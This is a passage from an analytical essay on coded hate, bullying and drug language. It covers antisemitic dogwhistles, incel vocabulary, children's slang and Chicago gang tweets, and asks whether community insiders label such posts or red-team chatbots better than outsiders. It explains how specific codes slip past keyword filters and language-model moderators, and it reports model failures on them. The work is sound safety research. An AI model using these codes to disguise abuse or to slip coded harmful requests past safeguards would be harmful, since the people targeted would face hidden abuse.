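# Community insiders as annotators and red-teamers for coded harmful language

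## What is coded harmful language, and who counts as an insider?

Coded language consists of words, numbers, emojis or symbols whose harmful meaning is clear to a group but not to most other people. White supremacists, drug sellers, people who self-harm and school bullies all use it, for different reasons. Social media filters, and chatbots deciding whether to answer a request, learn what counts as harmful largely from examples that people have labelled. If those people misread a code, the systems learn the misreading. One remedy is to recruit people who know the code from experience to label texts or to find faults in AI systems by attacking them. But these insiders disagree with one another, some have a stake in the answer, and the work can hurt them.

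The best-known code of this sort is three pairs of parentheses, which some antisemites put around a name or a word. ADL's *Echo* explains the usage in the hate-symbol database of the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism. Around a name, the parentheses tell readers "in the know" that the person is Jewish. Around a word, they imply "Jewish", so (((banker))) means "Jewish banker". The practice grew out of a 2014 podcast that played an echo effect whenever someone mentioned a Jewish name. It stayed fairly obscure until the spring of 2016, when antisemites began to use it on Jewish journalists.

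A platform can't block this symbol with a list of banned words, because it contains no words. Most search engines drop punctuation, and CBS News' *Neo-Nazis tag (((Jews))) on Twitter as hate speech, politics collide* reported that typing the symbol into Twitter's search box produced only an error message. A filter that matched the punctuation would also catch the wrong people. After the press wrote about the symbol, thousands of anti-hate activists and others put the parentheses around their own screen names in solidarity. Others reversed the parentheses for the same purpose, and then some antisemites adopted the reversed version to announce that they were not Jewish. Because both forms now had hostile and friendly users, the only way to tell them apart was to look at who was writing and about whom.

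Ordinary words are harder still. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, describe two exchanges between young gamers. In one, friends admire a skilled player's stream and somebody says "let him cook", which roughly means that he's good and should be left to it. In the other, a player scoffs at a challenger, and his friend answers "let him cook" with a laugh, followed by a row of skull emojis. Banning the phrase to stop the mockery would also block the praise.

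### Kinds of code

"Let him cook" is slang, informal vocabulary typical of a generation or social scene. Most slang is harmless and isn't meant to be secret. It becomes coded language when it conveys an insult that a parent or moderator would miss.

A cryptolect is an in-group vocabulary that excludes or misleads outsiders. Klein and Golbeck (2024), in *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities*, apply the term to the speech of incels, an online community of men with a misogynist and often violent ideology. Their lexicon covers roots, prefixes and affixes as well as common words, which suits a vocabulary that its speakers extend by combining such parts. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of whether language models can decode extremist cryptolects, cites a count of more than 1,500 distinct words with the suffix *-cel* alone.

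A dogwhistle is an ordinary-looking expression that carries a second, hostile meaning for those who know it. Outsiders can miss that meaning entirely, whereas with a cryptolect they at least notice that they don't understand. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, collected 340 dogwhistles. Their main example is "cosmopolitan", which means worldly to most listeners and Jewish to a few. The ordinary meaning lets the speaker deny the hostile one. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), from a research network on online extremism, recounts how a local politician of the German far-right party AfD shared a video about blood-drinking elites that mentioned "an Austrian painter" and set a juice-box emoji, a code for Jews, beside the word "elite". After a national outcry, she said she hadn't known that Hitler painted or what the emoji stood for, which nobody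 can disprove. Dogwhistles are also hard to research because, as Mendelsohn and colleagues note, people outside the in-group may not know that a given dogwhistle exists and so can't look for it.

In filter-evading spelling, the writer respells a word or replaces it with an arbitrary substitute so that software won't match it, while readers still know which word is meant. White supremacists on the anonymous message board 4chan invented a set of such substitutes for slurs. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (2024) cites research on moderation and varied wording in pro-eating-disorder communities on Instagram.

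A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the group it targeted now use among themselves without hostility. Here the typical mistake is to punish the harmless use. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran posts with three slurs through several moderation systems, and one of them, WildGuard, flagged every single reclaimed use as harmful. (Its makers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so social media posts were not its home ground.)

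### How codes spread

Coded words spread beyond the communities that coin them. In *Lexical laundering*, Benzoni (2026) traced the spread of antisemitic vocabulary from 4chan for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. He drew on about 305,000 antisemitic posts that ISD had gathered from more than 15 platforms and forums between September 2025 and March 2026. He uses "lexical laundering" to mean the process by which a fringe word enters mainstream speech but keeps its original meaning for the people who knew it first. Users familiar with both 4chan and X bring the word to X. Less radical users then pick it up without the context and repeat it until it sounds normal. As the word spreads, its original meaning becomes easier to deny.

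Benzoni orders four cases by how far each has spread. Compound slurs that 4chan users build on a homophobic suffix have spread little. Nearly three-quarters of the uses ISD found were still on 4chan, apparently because nobody can pass them off as a joke about something else. "Gorillion", an invented number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, was used at a steady rate on the forums for years, then rose sharply on X from October 2023, as the war in Gaza unfolded. "Goyslop" has spread further. It combines the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew with a word for bad food, and began as shorthand for a conspiracy theory in which Jewish elites feed the public junk to weaken it. Health and wellness influencers now use it for processed food, one of them in 37 videos within six months. The suffix "-maxxing" has spread furthest. It came from incel forums and lost its incel associations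 as it spread to TikTok, where it just means making the most of something. Extremists have since started attaching it to antisemitic words.

"Goyslop" is hard to label because some people who write it mean the conspiracy theory, and spell it out for newcomers, while others mean ultra-processed snacks. Benzoni gives examples of both uses but doesn't count them, so we know that the old meaning survives for part of the audience but not how large that part is.

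His advice is to watch how words migrate instead of maintaining lists. ISD's experience supports him, because only 30 to 50 percent of the posts that matched one of its roughly 1,000 keywords were relevant. He also argues that newer filters, which compare meanings instead of spellings, will miss laundered words because they are so close to normal talk about food and health. That looks too pessimistic as a general rule. ISD sorted its posts with a language model that worked from a written definition of antisemitism, and the model matched hand-coded samples well, with an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But the model only received posts that matched the keyword list, which ISD's researchers had spent years building, so a coinage they had not yet met would not have reached it.

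### Three kinds of insider

An insider knows a code from personal experience, while an expert outsider learned it through study or clinical practice, like the doctoral sociology scholars who labelled extremist vocabulary for *IYKYK*. Insiders can still be in very different positions.

Speakers are people who use the code or used to. They know the newest terms and have the best chance of telling a sincere use from a parody. People can become speakers quite quickly. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) looked at the comments under one very popular TikTok video and found users explaining to others how to use far-right dogwhistles correctly.

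Targets are the people the code attacks. They know how it affects them, but they often learn of it only when somebody uses it on them, as Jewish journalists did in 2016. A Jewish reader may have grown up with the word "goy" without ever coming across "goyslop". *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a project that recruited women journalists to label harassment against women journalists.

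Other people share the setting without necessarily using the code or being harmed by it, such as a bully's classmates or the residents of a street where dealers work. They can supply the local facts that a meaning depends on. One person may well hold several of these positions. For example, the 24 children aged 11 to 14 in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study speak the slang and live among the people it hurts.

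Which position matters most depends on the harm. In extremist communities the speakers are often the perpetrators, and the targets are other people. A platform that wants a fluent speaker of neo-Nazi code must therefore recruit a current or former neo-Nazi. Targets have every reason to care about the answer, but they may not know the code. With self-harm, the speakers are mostly the people at risk, and there is usually no separate target. They may be hiding from their parents, looking for company, or trying to keep a post from being removed, and the material may still harm an annotator recruited from among them. The roles are more mixed in bullying and drugs. A child who uses a mocking phrase may later be the target of it, and drug slang is shared by sellers, who profit, and buyers, who may die.

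Lived experience, meaning first-hand experience of the condition, group or setting that a text is about, overlaps with all this but is distinct. Someone who recovered from an eating disorder without ever visiting a forum about it has lived experience, but may not know any of the coded terms used there.

### From a label to a filter

An annotator labels texts or images so that developers can train or test a system on them. Usually, a company or research team defines the harm, collects posts, has several annotators judge each one, and merges their answers into a gold label, which it treats as correct. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, learns to reproduce the gold labels and then scores new posts. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, calls this kind of classification a core detection mechanism, on which automated filtering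 and later moderation steps depend.

Merging annotators' labels can hide an insider's judgment. Google's Perspective API, for years the most widely used public scorer of toxic language, was trained on the share of annotators who saw a given quality in a text. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) explains that if 3 out of 10 annotators found a text toxic, its target score was 0.3. If those three were the only ones who knew the code, the system would still be trained to give the post a low score. A platform that acts on scores above 0.7, the cut-off that Chance and Chang used for identity attacks, would then leave the post up.

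Perspective did do badly on coded language. When Mendelsohn and colleagues replaced the name of the group in hateful sentences with a dogwhistle, Perspective rated the sentences far less toxic. *Decoding Hate*, the programme essay of a New York University research project, says that roughly three-quarters of the antisemitic comments in published studies fell below Perspective's thresholds. It faults many of the field's datasets for relying on crowdworkers who lacked the context and training to judge such material. Neither result shows that the annotators caused the failures, since a classifier can also fail on a word that was rare in its training data.

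Perspective retires at the end of 2026, and platforms are moving to large language models that apply a written policy to each post. Labels are still needed to measure how well these models work. Chance and Chang tested such systems on 300 posts, each judged by at least five members of the relevant community. For one system, Google's ShieldGemma, they added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model then gave lower scores to both hostile and reclaimed posts, and got no better at telling them apart. Its F1 score against the community's labels still rose from 0.45 to 0.64, because it had been flagging too many reclaimed posts. Splitting the posts into hostile and reclaimed, using the same labels, was necessary to show that the gain came from leniency towards both.

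*Legilimens* (2024) describes two common safeguards for chatbots: filters that block unsafe prompts and responses, and training that teaches the model to reject unsafe prompts. Annotators may label the data for this training by marking which requests the model should refuse, or which of two answers is safer. An annotator who mistakes a coded request for an innocent one will prefer the helpful answer, and the model learns to give it.

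A red-teamer, by contrast, tries to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the fault. An annotator labels a given text, whereas a red-teamer starts with the system and a rough idea of a harm, writes something, reads the reply and tries again. This requires fluency in the coded language as well as the ability to recognise it. Someone who spots a coded insult at once may still be unable to write ten lines that would pass on the forum it came from. Red-teamers also can't be scored against gold labels, and finding one new fault is more useful than repeating an old one many times. Someone then has to annotate the system's replies as harmful or not.

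### Applying a rule or reporting a reading

Developers also have to decide whether annotators should apply a fixed rule to each item (prescriptive annotation) or report their own reading of it (descriptive annotation). Röttger and colleagues, who introduced the distinction, argue that a company with a content policy needs prescriptive labels, because it wants a model that applies one standard consistently, while a researcher who studies how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones. A dataset whose makers never chose between the two is of little use for either purpose.

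They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Annotators with the full guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for those who gave their own feeling and 72.5% for those with the short definition. People who get only a brief definition apparently fall back on their own views.

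Bhandari concludes that it helps to recruit people with an insider's perspective when annotators are free to interpret, and that random third parties are enough when there is a precise codebook. That is reasonable for open abuse, but for coded language, it mostly shifts the need for insider knowledge to whoever writes the codebook. A codebook can tell annotators how to label a juice box only if its author knows it is used as code, and twenty outsiders with the same incomplete codebook will agree with each other while all missing the same post. A prescriptive project may not need insiders to do the labelling, but it needs them to help write the rules and to help update them whenever the code changes.

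### Measuring agreement

Percentages like these flatter annotators when the harm is rare. Take two people, A and B, who label the same 100 posts.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **A does not flag** | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| **Total** | 16 | 84 | 100 |

They give the same label to 8 + 80 = 88 posts, so their raw agreement is 88%. But A flags 12% of posts and B flags 16%. If each of them handed out flags at random at those rates, both would flag 0.12 × 0.16 = 1.9% of the posts and both would pass 0.88 × 0.84 = 73.9%. They would match on about 75.8% by luck. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they reached beyond luck, as a share of the most they could have reached beyond luck:

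κ = (0.88 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. The 88% agreement came mostly from the 80 posts that neither person flagged. They agreed on 8 of the 20 posts that at least one of them flagged.

Real samples can be more lopsided than this. VOX-Pol's researchers labelled 2,446 TikTok posts by hand, found through 34 hashtags chosen for the purpose, and only about 3% were unambiguously antisemitic. A further 19% were ambiguous, and these contained the coded language. If only the unambiguous posts count as harmful, an annotator who flagged nothing would agree with a perfect annotator on about 97% of the sample, with a kappa of 0. Chance and Chang's sample was less lopsided. About 59% of their posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would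 have been right 59% of the time, and most of the systems they tested did no better. The systems' kappa against the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 with full guidelines, 0.20 for personal feeling and 0.15 with the short definition, a much wider gap than the gap in percentages. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels and graded scales, and for the table above it is about 0.50 as well.

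All these measures treat the annotators as interchangeable. Suppose A grew up with the code and B did not. The four posts that only A flagged may be insults that B didn't recognize, and the eight that only B flagged may be jokes among friends. Kappa counts all twelve as the same kind of disagreement.

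## What do insiders understand that trained outsiders miss?

Two research teams have given insiders and outsiders the same material and compared their answers. One used tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, and the other used the slang of 11- to 14-year-olds. In both studies, outsiders could usually tell what a post or phrase was about but often missed that it was hostile. Neither team could independently check whether the insiders were right, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence.

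### Four annotators in Chicago

A team at Columbia University wanted software that would detect aggression and grief in the tweets of gang-involved youth, so that social and outreach workers could step in before an online quarrel turned violent. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had two insiders and two trained students label the same 1,851 tweets, all with images, for aggression, loss and substance use. They had found the tweets by starting with Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old who called herself a gang member and died in 2014, and tracing her Twitter contacts.

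A Chicago violence prevention organisation chose the two insiders at the team's request. One was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who did outreach for the organisation. Both were African American. A researcher showed them the labelling software and explained the project, but did not define the three categories, because the team wanted to learn how people from the community would define them. The insiders typically finished labelling within 48 hours of receiving the data.

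The students were two women in their early twenties, one African American and one white, studying for master's degrees in social work. The team picked them for their experience with adolescents, criminal justice and young people of colour. Their training began with a briefing on local geography, gang rivalries and violence, based on what insiders had told the team. They then spent a week reading the accounts of twenty Twitter users and labelled 100 practice tweets, and an experienced annotator checked their labels for misreadings.

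The students also learned a method called Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM), and few outsiders who label tweets for a living get this much preparation. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in detail. The annotator first writes down what a post seems to mean on its own, to expose any assumptions. She then looks up unfamiliar words, emojis and hashtags, studies the author and the author's contacts, searches for offline events the post may refer to, and reads the replies. Finally, she compares her new reading with the first, records the evidence for any change, and chooses a label.

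The table gives the share of tweets each person flagged, followed by the correlations between their labels (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance).

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Insider 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Insider 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Student with student | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
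| Insider with insider | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students with insiders | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The training seems to have worked for loss and substance use, where the students' pooled labels matched the insiders' pooled labels more closely than the two insiders' labels matched each other.

The pairs disagreed, however, about whether 19% of the tweets, or roughly 350, were aggressive, if a tweet counts as aggressive for a pair when either member flagged it. In about 95% of those cases, the insiders had flagged the tweet and the students had not.

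The published rates imply that both insiders flagged the same tweet as aggressive about 190 times, while both students did so only about 20 times. Raw agreement alone would still favor the students, who gave the same answer on aggression for 94% of tweets, compared with 87% for the insiders.

### What the insiders recognised

The researchers interviewed each insider about 40 tweets on which the annotators had disagreed. Some of the differences came from the insiders' knowledge of places and circumstances. One image showed a handmade card, and an insider explained that people make such cards in prison and send them home, so she labelled the tweet as loss. Another showed people queuing outside a house, which both insiders took to be a place that sold drugs. A third showed hand-drawn faces, and the insiders saw at once that each was a well-known local rapper who had died by violence.

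Insiders also know what hand gestures mean. "Throwing up" a gang's sign signals membership or support, while "throwing down" the same sign signals contempt. Hand gestures appeared in 572 of the images, and for those tweets the two pairs disagreed about aggression roughly 42% of the time, compared with 19% overall. A gesture made neither student significantly more likely to flag a tweet. The students instead disagreed with each other over handguns, a sign of danger that anybody would notice.

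Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more outsiders as annotators, a common remedy for poor labels, would probably not have revealed that gestures mattered.

Joints produced the opposite pattern. When a joint was visible and the pairs disagreed about substance use, the students had flagged the tweet about 95% of the time, though this covers only about 45 tweets. The insiders evidently didn't take a joint in the picture to mean that the tweet was about drugs.

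Frey and colleagues discuss a tweet in which a man said he was smoking marijuana and called it by the name of a rival he had allegedly killed. Insiders explained that gang members do this to insult the rival's gang and remind everyone of the killing. Someone who labelled the tweet as substance use would have understood that he was smoking marijuana but missed the taunt.

### Knowledge or caution?

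Patton and colleagues suggest that part of the gap between students and insiders in labeling aggression comes from differences in stakes rather than knowledge. Missing a threat is a minor error for a student but could mean the death of someone an insider knows. The students may also have been reluctant to label aggression because they wanted to avoid reinforcing a stereotype of young Black people as violent.

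The effect of unequal costs is easy to work out. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability *p* that a tweet is a real threat. Let *M* be the harm done by missing a real threat, and *F* the harm done by flagging a harmless tweet. Flagging is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a threat and flagging a harmless tweet are equally bad, the annotator should flag a tweet once a threat is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should flag it once the probability of a threat reaches 10%. Two annotators who know the same things about a tweet, and who both put that probability at 30%, will therefore label it differently if one weighs the errors equally and the other considers a miss nine times as bad.

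Some of the figures fit this account. The insiders flagged more than four in five of the tweets that the students had flagged as aggressive, and a great many more, as expected if they applied a lower threshold to much the same evidence. But a lower threshold alone would hardly explain why gestures were so important to one pair and irrelevant to the other, or why the insiders were more relaxed about joints. I think both causes were at work, though we can't tell from Patton and colleagues' data how much of the gap each explains.

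Flagging too much also harms people. Patton and colleagues cite a gang raid in New York in which police misread young Black men's gestures on Facebook and arrested over 100 people, some of whom had no part in the crime. An annotator who lives near the shootings and a teenager whose photograph the police may see have good reasons to want different thresholds for flagging. Whoever runs the project has to choose one, and it seems wrong to let the choice depend on who happens to be labelling.

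The comparison has other weaknesses. Only four people took part, and the insiders' own rates of 13.4% and 20.3% are far apart. Patton and colleagues' confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of tweets, but not for differences in how other residents would have labelled them. The two pairs also had different instructions. The insiders used their own notion of aggression, while the students followed a procedure that required them to consider alternative meanings. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with detailed and brief guidelines showed that instructions alone can change labels a great deal. The insiders also worked fast and admitted in the interviews that they had sometimes clicked the wrong label.

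The study also had no independent truth to check the labels against, and Patton and colleagues doubt that tweets like these have one correct label. Some of what the insiders supplied can still be checked. For example, people outside the study could confirm whether the drawing shows dead rappers. Whether a tweet was aggressive is harder to check, because nobody compared the labels with what happened next between the people involved. The Chicago results are therefore good evidence that insiders know relevant facts that a careful outsider lacks. They are weak evidence that the students missed three-quarters of the aggression, even though a simple comparison of the rates would suggest it.

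### What insiders can pass on

Asking insiders what they know isn't enough to draw it out. Frey and colleagues hired two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs and recently completed a violence prevention programme. At first, both men saw their knowledge as ordinary sense for getting around their neighbourhoods and social media rather than as expertise. They left vital facts out of their explanations because they couldn't tell which ones outsiders lacked. To address this, the researchers had them interpret tweets alongside people who knew nothing of gang life. The two men then started on the official data, beginning with 185 tweets.

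The insiders' explanations ruled out some apparent threats as well as revealing hidden ones. In one tweet, a user denied killing somebody's friend and said he didn't know him. This reads like a reference to a murder, but the insiders recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Song lyrics appeared so often that Frey and colleagues thought many of their labels would have been wrong without the insiders' help.

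Students could learn some of this and apply it. One student worked out the meaning of a tweet that no insider had explained, in which emojis replaced several words. She knew from earlier notes that clapping hands stood for shooting and that "lacking" meant letting opponents catch you off guard. She concluded that the tweet warned people in gang life never to be without a gun.

A codebook can record vocabulary of this kind, but knowledge of last week's funeral, or of which two groups have just fallen out, goes out of date too quickly. Frey and colleagues found that the insiders had less to add about general language as the work went on, but the students still needed them for new events and conflicts. No glossary will list a landmark that stands for a party's location, or a boy's first name, when everyone nearby knows he has just died. Shared ethnicity didn't supply such facts either. One of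 the two students in the later comparison was African American, and both flagged aggression in fewer than 5% of tweets.

The project's software improved too. Frey and colleagues used the insiders' interpretations to build a part-of-speech tagger, a program that identifies nouns, verbs and so on. It labeled 89.8% of words correctly, compared with 81.5% for an existing tagger made for Twitter. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to the insiders, because a tagger built for Chicago tweets should do better on them than a general one, whoever interpreted the tweets. The team also reduced 26 themes from the interpretations to aggression, loss and "other", and used these categories to train a classifier.

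Patton, Frey and colleagues later reported in *Contextual Analysis of Social Media* (2020) that a classifier trained on contextual CASM labels outperformed one trained on labels assigned by a program. So reading posts in context did produce more useful labels for the classifier. But a test of the insiders' contribution would need to compare the CASM labels with labels from people working without the insiders' help.

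### Saving the insiders' time

Few projects can have insiders read everything. In Frey and colleagues' procedure, two students labelled each tweet, and an insider or a senior member of the lab settled any disagreement. This can miss aggression that neither student notices. In the later comparison, the pairs disagreed about aggression on roughly 350 tweets, and about 330 of those were tweets that neither student had flagged. Because the students agreed about them, there was no disagreement for an insider to settle. Frey and colleagues also had the insiders keep labelling a random sample, which could have caught such cases.

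Patton and colleagues tried to predict where students and insiders would disagree. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a tweet a weight and converts the sum of the weights into a probability. One model used nine things visible in the images, including handguns, hand gestures, joints, tattoos and money. Another used the 500 most common words and emojis, and a third used both sets of features. They trained each model on the tweets the annotators had labelled first and tested it on the rest.

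After only 50 tweets, the image version reached an F1 score of about 0.55. The baseline, which picked tweets at random in the right proportion, scored about 0.25. Suppose students and insiders would label 250 of 1,000 new tweets differently, and an insider has time to check 250. A random selection would contain about 63 of the disputed tweets, while a model with precision and recall of 0.55 would find about 138. Using words made the predictions worse because, with 500 words and so few tweets, the model fit coincidental patterns.

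That is a useful saving, but people had marked the nine features in every image by hand, so a project would have to do the same or use a reliable image detector. The model can also learn only from the features on the list. Prison cards and portraits of dead rappers weren't on it, and they are too rare for the model to learn from even if they had been. A project that relied on such predictions would send its insiders many hand gestures but leave the prison card with the students. It would still need to draw random samples and talk with insiders about what they see in them.

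### Children, parents and moderators

Mehta and Giunchiglia made a similar comparison for children's slang. They collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos, and tested the 24 children described earlier, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models. They asked what an expression means, how its meaning changes between platforms, and how somebody could use it to cause harm. The scores are percentages.

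| | Harmful use | Context | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–14 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Moderators | 38.0 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Parents | 35.0 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude | 42.3 | 56.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | 38.4 | 52.3 | 64.2 |
| Gemini | 36.2 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 | 32.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 |

The adults and the models knew what most of the expressions meant, but they did about half as well at recognising harmful uses. Despite their professional experience, the moderators scored only three points higher than the parents. For example, "you ate that up" praises a performance, but under a selfie, with "I guess" and a skull emoji added, it mocks the person who posted it. An adult who has looked up the phrase knows it as praise and can easily miss the mockery.

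The models did worst on expressions that had gained a harmful meaning over time. Claude, the best of the four, detected 41.5% of these, compared with 48.9% of insults disguised as something innocent and 75.8% of direct risks such as open exclusion. Parents had particular trouble with new slang, and recognised 31% of expressions less than three months old.

The test favoured the children, so these numbers are less decisive than they look beside the ones from Chicago. Mehta and Giunchiglia scored answers against interpretations that people of the children's own age had validated. Children aged 11 to 14 had also helped to explain the expressions in focus groups while the dataset was being developed. There were 24 of them, as in the test, and they were apparently the same children, who would therefore be expected to do well. The published method describes a stratified sample, balanced by gender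 and spread across ages and platforms. But according to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, recruited 24 of her friends to create the dataset.

How serious this is depends on the question. Slang means whatever its speakers use it to mean, so asking speakers is the right way to write an answer key, provided that other speakers take the test. Harm is harder to settle this way, because a group of friends may agree that a phrase is only teasing when the child on the receiving end would disagree, or they may see an insult where a stranger meant none. The score of 92% shows that the children largely agreed on which uses were harmful, but not that they were right.

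The groups also did different tasks. The children saw screenshots from the platforms, explained expressions in their own words and judged hypothetical exchanges. The parents filled in an online questionnaire, and the moderators worked through standardised borderline cases. The models received only the expression and had to list possible dangers. A screenshot helps a great deal with a phrase like "let him cook", whose meaning depends on the surrounding conversation. Mehta and Giunchiglia report high agreement between scorers, with a kappa of 0.86 for harmful use, but this only means that the scorers applied the key consistently.

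I still expect that a fair test would find a gap. Parents had to interpret expressions from games they may never have played, and a 57-point difference is probably too large for the format alone to explain. How much of the gap would remain is unknown.

A larger study in China has a different bias. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 66 people aged 13 to 21 to look for language that adults consider harmless and young people find toxic. The participants contributed messages they had received, and three adult researchers removed any that they also considered toxic. The participants also judged texts from earlier datasets that adult annotators had labelled harmless. The researchers analysed 3,588 utterances that the young people had marked as toxic. Because they kept only material that adults had judged harmless, they could find harms that adults had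 missed but not harms that young people had missed.

Much of that material wasn't coded. A typical remark that GPT-4o missed was that everyone knows whether you've worked hard. Any adult knows those words, but the remark is sarcasm aimed at someone who hasn't worked hard. The participants also tolerated remarks from friends that they would have resented from strangers. Young people therefore differ from adults partly because they know the relationship between the people involved and partly because they have a different view of what hurts, and a glossary of youth slang wouldn't help adults with either.

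### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun Mehta and Giunchiglia's test on models from 2026, and there is little follow-up work on the same slang. *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang* (Ishita and Mamidi, 2025), for example, tested translation into Hindi, with models from the same period as those in the original test. Two studies of other slang give some idea of how newer models would do.

*CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about harm. It covers 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords, 427 of them harmful, which six models had to classify from the expression alone. With English instructions, the F1 scores for the harmful class were 66.2 out of 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60.7 for GPT-5.5 and 49.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models had most trouble with puns on sound and with irony or metaphor, where no openly offensive word signals the hostility.

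GPT-5.5's handling of "4000+" closely resembles the pattern among parents and moderators. The term is a coded curse that wishes death on someone's whole family, based on how the number sounds in Chinese. GPT-5.5 correctly explained the term and added that people use it to evade filters. But when asked whether it was harmful, GPT-5.5 answered no, as did three of the other five models. So a model can contain the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it when the question changes. A developer who tests only whether a model can define coded terms will miss this fault.

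The models' scores need some caveats. "4000+" is usually just a number, so calling it harmless is a somewhat understandable error when it appears without a surrounding sentence. The labels used to score the models also weren't independent of them, because GPT-5.5 drafted the labels and graduate students who knew the slang then checked and corrected them. Even people familiar with the slang sometimes disagreed about harm. When three annotators independently labelled a sample for it, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.69.

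Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, measured how much context helps models define queer slang. They checked 50 answers by hand for each condition. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70% of the time, and many of its mistakes were everyday meanings, such as the animal for "bear". Given an example sentence and told that the term was queer slang, it was right every time. Llama 4 Scout, a freely downloadable model, went from 64% to 90%. The models received the sentence and the hint together, so it is unclear which helped more.

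Mehta and Giunchiglia told the models in the prompt that the expressions belonged to Generation Alpha but gave them no example sentence, so the scores probably understate what the same models could have done with a whole conversation. But Denitto and Savoldi's results don't show that context closes the gap in recognising harm. They had removed hostile examples from their data, and some otherwise correct definitions left out that a term was a reclaimed slur or that it could hurt when outsiders used it. Claude had also probably seen many of the example sentences in training. It picked out the original wording from altered versions in roughly 60% of cases, while the other models did so in 17% or fewer.

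### What a fair test needs

The first requirement is evidence about what each post meant that doesn't come from the annotators being tested. For a threat, this might be the sender's later account, the recipient's reaction, or a record of what followed. For bullying, researchers could ask the child who received the message and keep that child off the panel. Where only other speakers can settle the meaning, a separate group of them should write the answer key. All these sources have faults, since senders lie and recipients misunderstand, but their faults differ from the annotators'.

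With such evidence, researchers could distinguish knowing the code better from being more cautious. Suppose they have 200 posts, of which 50 are known to be hostile. An insider flags 40 of the hostile posts and 30 of the 150 harmless ones. A student flags 20 of the hostile posts and 5 of the harmless ones. The insider caught twice as many hostile posts, so she appears to understand the code far better.

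Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") for this problem. It is the difference between the rate of correct flags and the rate of false alarms, after converting each rate into a distance along a bell curve:

d′ = z(correct flags) − z(false alarms)

The insider's rates are 80% and 20%, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.7. The student's are 40% and 3.3%, so d′ = −0.25 − (−1.83) ≈ 1.6. The two are almost equally good at telling hostile posts from harmless ones, but the insider flags more readily. If the student had also raised 30 false alarms, her d′ would have been only 0.6, which would show a real lack of understanding. Neither the Chicago flagging rates nor the children's scores allow this calculation, because it requires a count of false alarms against an independent answer key and plenty of harmless posts that contain the same words and gestures as the hostile ones.

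Insiders and outsiders should see the same screenshots of posts and answer the same questions. Half of each group should work from a shared definition of harm, and the other half from their own judgement. If the shared definition mostly closes the gap between the groups, they had different standards, but if the gap persists, they probably have different knowledge. Each group needs enough members, perhaps dozens, to distinguish group differences from individual ones. The posts should be recent enough that no model has trained on them.

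Finally, some of the outsiders should receive notes written by insiders who aren't taking part. Their improvement over outsiders without notes would measure how much of the insiders' knowledge can be written down, and any remaining gap between them and the participating insiders would measure what a project still has to hire insiders for.

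## Can scholars or language models take the insiders' place?

No university would hire most fluent speakers of extremist code, and they have little reason to help. Mendelsohn and colleagues, who compiled a glossary of dogwhistles, call themselves outsiders to nearly all the groups it covers and adversaries of many. They note that members who explained a dogwhistle would make it less useful to their own group. They therefore drew on academic papers, press coverage, blogs and wikis.

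In *IYKYK*, Christine de Kock and her colleagues had doctoral scholars label the vocabulary of an incel forum and a white supremacist forum, then tested whether language models could do the same work. Forum members wrote all the posts, but the researchers did not ask them about the labels.

### From 19.4 million posts to two word lists

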